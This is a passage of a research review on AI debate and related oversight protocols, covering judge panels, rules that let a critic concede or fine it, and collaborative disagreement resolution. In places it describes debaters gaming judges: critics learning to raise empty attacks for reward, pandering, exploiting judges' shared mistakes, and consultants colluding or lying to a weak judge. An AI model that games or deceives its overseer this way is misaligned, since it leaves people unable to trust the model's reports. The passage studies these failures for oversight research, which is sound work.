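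Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, looked for polarization using a scale like Moscovici and Zavalloni's, from −3 to +3. They assigned four agents starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, had them discuss a question until they agreed, and then asked each for its own rating. Across 24 runs with three models and varied wording, the average rating fell from 1.5 to 1.41, a change small enough to be chance. The final average lay between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs, so the agents mostly compromised.

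The researchers then tested whether adding one sentence to every agent's instructions would produce polarization. A sentence telling agents to say what they really thought made them talk two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed near the middle. A sentence making them more receptive to new arguments raised the average rating by 0.19 points, but not reliably. Only a sentence about not wanting to hold the group up changed the average reliably, lowering it by 0.23 points.

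The explanation based on new arguments would predict little polarization here. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they rarely tell each other anything they could not have produced themselves, whereas people bring different experiences to a discussion and can surprise each other. But the agents' starting ratings were also assigned, so they may have been easy to give up, and one version of the instructions produced a shift of −0.44. The experiment therefore shows only that discussion does not always polarize models.

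Fadel and colleagues got a rather different result when their 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections in groups. After ten rounds, opinions varied less in the groups than among the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the 108 group runs, all the agents that still took a side took the same one. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (most extreme), the agents' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 when they worked alone.

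These groups became more extreme, but they started with 12 agents on each side and one neutral agent, so they had no clear initial lean to exaggerate. A small early advantage for one side may have grown as agents read each other's replies, or the model's own bias may have moved the group toward that side. The model that scored their opinions also tended to rate texts as more extreme than a human reader did, though this would affect the scores of agents working alone too.

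The task may explain why one set of agents compromised and the other did not. Liu, Shang and colleagues' agents had to agree on a number, and a number in the middle is an obvious compromise. Fadel and colleagues' agents only had to write their opinions and were not told to agree. A panel choosing between two debaters is closer to the second case in one respect, since it cannot choose the middle.

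Fadel and colleagues also tried to preserve disagreement. Their most effective method removed the agents' names, grouped the arguments by side and let an agent change its opinion only if the change went in the same direction whichever side it read first. This kept more variety of opinion than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs. But like their other methods, it mostly delayed the loss of variety by about a round, so a jury would have less need to protect disagreement if it voted before talking.

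### Whether judges make different mistakes

Separate voting prevents judges from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. Judges who learned the same misconception before the debate can all make the same mistake without talking to each other. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways human judgements can introduce systematic errors into training. Combining the votes of judges who share these weaknesses would not cancel out the resulting errors.

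Model judges can also make mostly one kind of mistake. In 14 of the 20 conditions that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong solutions. In one set of logic puzzles, a judge erred after 8.3% of debates, each time by accepting a wrong solution. If copies of that judge formed a jury, a wrong solution that was likely to fool any one copy would be even more likely to win a majority.

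Using models from different companies on a panel should help, but perhaps less than it appears to. Fadel and colleagues cite earlier work on more than 350 language models, which found that models choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance. This overlap was greatest among the most accurate models. As models improve, a panel of them will make fewer mistakes, but its members may be less able to catch one another's remaining mistakes.

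Carro and colleagues' results fit this concern. When most judges in a panel held the false belief, a vote usually preserved the mistake, and adding more copies did not fix it. But their debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the panel. A debater trained on a panel's verdicts could search for mistakes that most of the judges shared, including ones that never appeared in a sample of ordinary debates.

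## Debate rules that loosen the tie between a debater and its side

Even with more judges, a debater still has a reason to defend a wrong answer. A developer can also change the debaters' rules, such as who picks the answers and whether anyone may concede. Researchers have tested some of these changes, though rarely in training, and have only proposed others.

| Change | Problem it targets | Evidence so far | Main cost |
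|---|---|---|---|
| One debater chooses its answer | Defending an answer the model rejects | Tested by relabelling old debates | The judge doubts more right answers |
| Both debaters choose | The same problem on both sides | Partly tested | They may agree, leaving no dispute |
| Record each debater's own answer first | Not knowing who is sincere | Used for measurement, effect on debaters untested | One more question per debater |
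| Each model argues both sides, in both orders | Skill or position deciding the verdict | Tested | Several times as many verdicts |
| Simultaneous speeches | The advantage of the last word | Tested, with mixed results | Last-round claims go unanswered |
| Simultaneous closing statements | The same advantage | Proposed | New claims still go unanswered |
| The critic may agree | Empty attacks | Tested, but the effect fades in training | Less reason to search |
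| Pay the critic for conceding | Empty attacks | Proposed in its simple form | Subtle flaws go unreported |
| Fine the critic for spurious attacks | Empty attacks | Proposed | Somebody must decide what is spurious |
| Word limit | Winning by volume | Tested in training | Less room to explain subtle errors |
| One critique, no rebuttal | The expense of long debates | Tested | Bluffs go unanswered |
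| Joint search for the point in dispute | Debaters who cannot concede | Tested without training | Agreement on a wrong answer |

### Letting debaters choose

In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, does not have to defend an answer it rejects. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the protagonist's answer was right for 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, and 71% of questions with images.

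The judge was more sceptical of the model's answer in open debate than in open consultancy, where the same model has no opponent. In debate, the judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer, and much better when the model had chosen the wrong one.

Scepticism can lower a judge's overall accuracy when the model is usually right. If the protagonist is right 84% of the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy on those questions cancels a gain of about five points (84/16) on the rest. On questions about a hidden text, open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts overall than open debate. On the other questions, open debate matched open consultancy only when the strongest judge decided. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy in training, where the model is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts.

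Open debate had essentially the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate, because Kenton and colleagues relabelled old debates instead of running new ones.

In the consultancy experiments, judges were fooled more often when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself than when it argued for one it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random include many easier questions, so they probably overstate how well judges catch a model's real mistakes.

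Kenton and colleagues did not test a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely, leaving it for later work. If both debaters picked the same answer, the judge could have no dispute to settle. Elasky and colleagues dropped a format with two proposers because neither proposer had a reason to engage with the other.

Debaters that choose their own side can also pander to the judge. Carro and colleagues' debaters rarely did so unless they had read a description of the judge, but a debater in training could learn the judge's preferences from its rewards.

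### Recording an answer before assigning a side

Asking a debater for its own answer before it learns its side takes almost no extra work. Carro and colleagues did this to find out which speeches went against a model's own view. In the proposer–critic debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the critic recorded before the first speech whether it agreed with the solution, and it could not switch later.

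Recording a debater's initial answer helps researchers interpret the debate, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes how the debater argues. The evidence from people is mixed. Participants in the lawsuit experiments judged more fairly if they read the evidence before learning their role, which suggests letting Bob read the lease and write down an answer before learning which side to argue. But Deutsch and Gerard's students became harder to sway once they had recorded an answer, which would be a drawback if the answer were wrong.

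A developer could also show the record to the judge, who would then know that Bob privately thinks the shopkeeper can leave. That would work only while the record didn't affect Bob's reward. Once the judge used the record, Bob would get more reward by recording "no" whenever it had to defend "no".

### Arguing both sides in both orders

If each model argues both sides of a question, a debater cannot win merely because it was assigned the easier answer, but this requires more verdicts. Carro and colleagues needed 24 per question to cover six pairs of models, two ways to assign the sides and two orders of presentation.

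Randomizing the order of the answers may be enough. Kenton and colleagues reran their 2024 debates with the answers in reverse order and found no significant change in average judge accuracy, only slightly less variation. Judges often favoured one position, more so in debate than in other formats, but the right answer appeared in each position equally often.

These methods make comparisons between debaters fairer, but in any single debate each debater must still defend its assigned side. A model trained this way would also practise defending wrong answers in half of its speeches.

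### Changing the timing and length of speeches

Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, which gave the second speaker an advantage. Simultaneous speeches remove that advantage, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between the two formats, perhaps because the right and wrong answers went second about equally often when debaters took turns.

When debaters give simultaneous speeches, neither side can answer a claim made in the last round. One proposed compromise is to take turns and then have both sides write closing statements at the same time. This is aimed at critics like the one Wells and colleagues trained, which saved its attack for the final speech. To stop this, the rules would also have to forbid new accusations in the closing statement, since the proposer still could not reply to them.

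Shorter debates use fewer resources, and word limits kept critics from overwhelming the judge in training. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit of debate from a single critique. A rebuttal can still be worth the extra resources when the critic bluffs and the judge is weak.

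Some errors would occur under any such rule. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw.

### Letting the critic agree

A critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer does not need to invent objections to a correct solution. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings on code and logic, adding such a critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

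In training at Google DeepMind, a critic that was allowed to agree learned to attack anyway, because attacking brought more reward. Allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. One set of instructions told the critic that if it found no error, it should point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking, but Kenton and colleagues found that this critic ended up quibbling like the others.

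The developer could instead reward the critic for conceding. Suppose the critic gets a reward of 0.2 whenever it confirms a solution, and otherwise gets the fraction of the judge's eight votes that go against the proposer. Attacking a correct solution might win one vote, worth 0.125, so the critic does better to confirm it. But if explaining a subtle flaw in a wrong solution would also win only one vote, the critic does better to confirm that solution too.

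The bonus for conceding also means that both players can gain if the critic never objects. Without the bonus, their rewards always add up to one, but it raises the total to 1.2 when the critic concedes and the judge accepts the solution. Giving the bonus only for correct concessions would avoid this, but that requires known answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

Another proposal is to penalize the critic when the proposer shows that an objection was spurious. If the debate's judge also decides which objections are spurious, the proposer has a reason to call them all spurious, and a judge who believes bad objections may also believe false dismissals of good ones.

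Letting debaters reason privately may be a gentler remedy, because a critic can then drop its bad objections before the judge sees them. Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning to save money. The debaters acting as critics often named several supposed flaws, realized that each was harmless and only then found a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Looking for the point in dispute together

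Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the obligation to defend an answer altogether. Their method borrows from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two models, called consultants, first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they have up to five turns to settle it:

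1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that the disagreement depends on.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is in each answer.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument.
4. The discussion ends if both now give the same answer.

The judge then reads everything and answers the question. In the lease example, the crux is whether Schedule C covers a lease signed in 2023. Bob would reread the opening line, see that it does not, and change its answer to "yes".

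Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of consultants on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. They kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at first. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates, each consultant had to keep defending its first answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
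|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always copying the stronger consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points and did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, debate was a weak baseline, since judges who saw a debate did no better than picking at random between the two consultants' answers. Disagreement resolution beat two consultants who never interact by only five points, and it did worse than them with GPT-4o and Claude.

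A judge who always copied the stronger consultant would have done slightly better still. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a subset where each consultant was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 conditions, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and debate 42%, so the discussions did more than pass on the stronger model's answer.

Both consultants in these debates defended answers they had chosen, not ones assigned to them. The experiment let them change their minds and also told them to cooperate and look for a crux, so it cannot show which change helped.

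The judge also contributed very little. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted what they had agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, even though the crux was supposed to give a weak judge something small to check. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by about three points with stronger judges. Stronger judges could apparently get useful information from an argument that stayed unresolved.

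Splitting an argument into small steps does not necessarily help either. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic and tried having it write short numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the steps. With a crux, unlike a list of steps, the reader knows which step matters.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when the consultant with the right answer abandons it and both end up wrong. The judge's scores imply that this happened in about 40% of the disputes between GPT-4o and Claude and about 30% of those between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. Their counts of each consultant's moves can also be used to calculate how often it gave up an answer in any one turn.

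| Consultant | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its concessions were almost no guide to which answer was correct. Kimi K2 was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which helps explain why its pair did well.

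Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants know how far to trust their own answers. They measure this with β, the average squared gap between a consultant's stated confidence and the result, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Each consultant's chance of ending up wrong is at most 4β, so both end up right with probability at least

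1 − 8β

This guarantees more than 50% only if β is below 0.0625. The four consultants scored between 0.24 and 0.27, averaged over all their moves. A consultant that always reported 50% would score 0.25. The theorem does not guarantee more than 50% at that level of self-knowledge, so the measured gains must have come from something else in the discussions.

The experiment left out mistakes that the consultants share from the start. Suppose two models are both right on 60 questions out of 100, disagree on 25 and give the same wrong answer on 15. Raising accuracy on the disputed questions by 12.9 points adds about three right answers, but it doesn't help with the 15 shared mistakes, because the models don't disagree about them. A critic assigned to attack the models' answers would at least have a reason to examine those 15.

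Cooperation against the judge is even harder to rule out. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow their instructions in good faith, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is dishonest. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because consultants who seek agreement lack a debater's incentive to expose the other's lie. Once one of them concedes, it also stops telling the judge what might be wrong.

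Training could make this worse. If both consultants earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their answer, the easiest strategy might be to agree at once on a plausible-sounding answer. Jiang and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not observe whether this happens.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem and show that in some cases the best way to learn from a judge is not an adversarial debate. They also show that a few mistaken verdicts can cause large errors in what a model learns. If a judge accepted nearly everything two consultants agreed on, the model would be trained on their shared mistakes.

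A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the consultants settle their dispute and then telling a third model to attack the result. Nobody seems to have tested this, but psychologists have studied groups that assign someone to disagree.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups that faced a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more thinking, and more original thinking. People may take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker had to make it.

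An AI told to disagree could have the same problem. A judge that knows about the instruction may discount a real flaw because it assumes the AI was just following orders to object. Hiding the instruction would make the AI's valid objections more credible, but also its empty ones. A machine judge may not react as people do, and researchers could test this by showing it identical critiques with different explanations of why the critic wrote them.

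Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, is more encouraging because it compares assigned dissent with none. Across laboratory studies, people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized a plan than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. Support was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which people also hear a complete opposing plan.

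So an AI told to disagree may be worth having even if a sincere dissenter would be better. Two copies of one model will often agree, and then the developer has to choose between an assigned critic and no critic. Schwenk's comparison also gives some support to having a critic attack one answer rather than requiring a second debater to defend a rival answer. But these studies measured how people thought and decided in groups, not whether a judge could detect a lie.

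### Fewer empty attacks and fewer real ones

Loosening a critic's tie to its side gives it less reason to bluff, but also less reason to look for flaws. If it can agree without penalty, it may read a long solution once, notice nothing and stop. A critic that gets no reward for agreeing, like the "defence lawyer" Kenton and colleagues have in mind, has to keep looking, though it may end up inventing a flaw.

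A fine for spurious attacks shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the critic earns 1 point for a real flaw and loses *L* points for a false alarm. If it thinks a suspected flaw is real with probability *p*, attacking is worthwhile only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no fine, the critic reports every suspicion. With a fine of 1, it reports those it thinks are probably right, and with a fine of 3, only those it is at least 75% sure of. If it has 100 suspicions, each with a 60% chance of being right, a fine of 3 stops it from reporting any of them. On average, this prevents 40 false alarms but also keeps 60 real flaws from the judge.

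The calculation assumes that the critic estimates its chances accurately. A critic that overestimates them at 80% would raise all 100 objections despite the fine, and debaters have tended to be overconfident. A larger fine would deter it, but would also deter better-calibrated critics from raising objections worth hearing.

The right fine also depends on how well the judge can check an objection. The shopkeeper can look up a clause in a minute, so she would want to hear about one with only a 10% chance of keeping her in the shop. A weak judge that believes most accusations would be better off with a critic that spoke less often.
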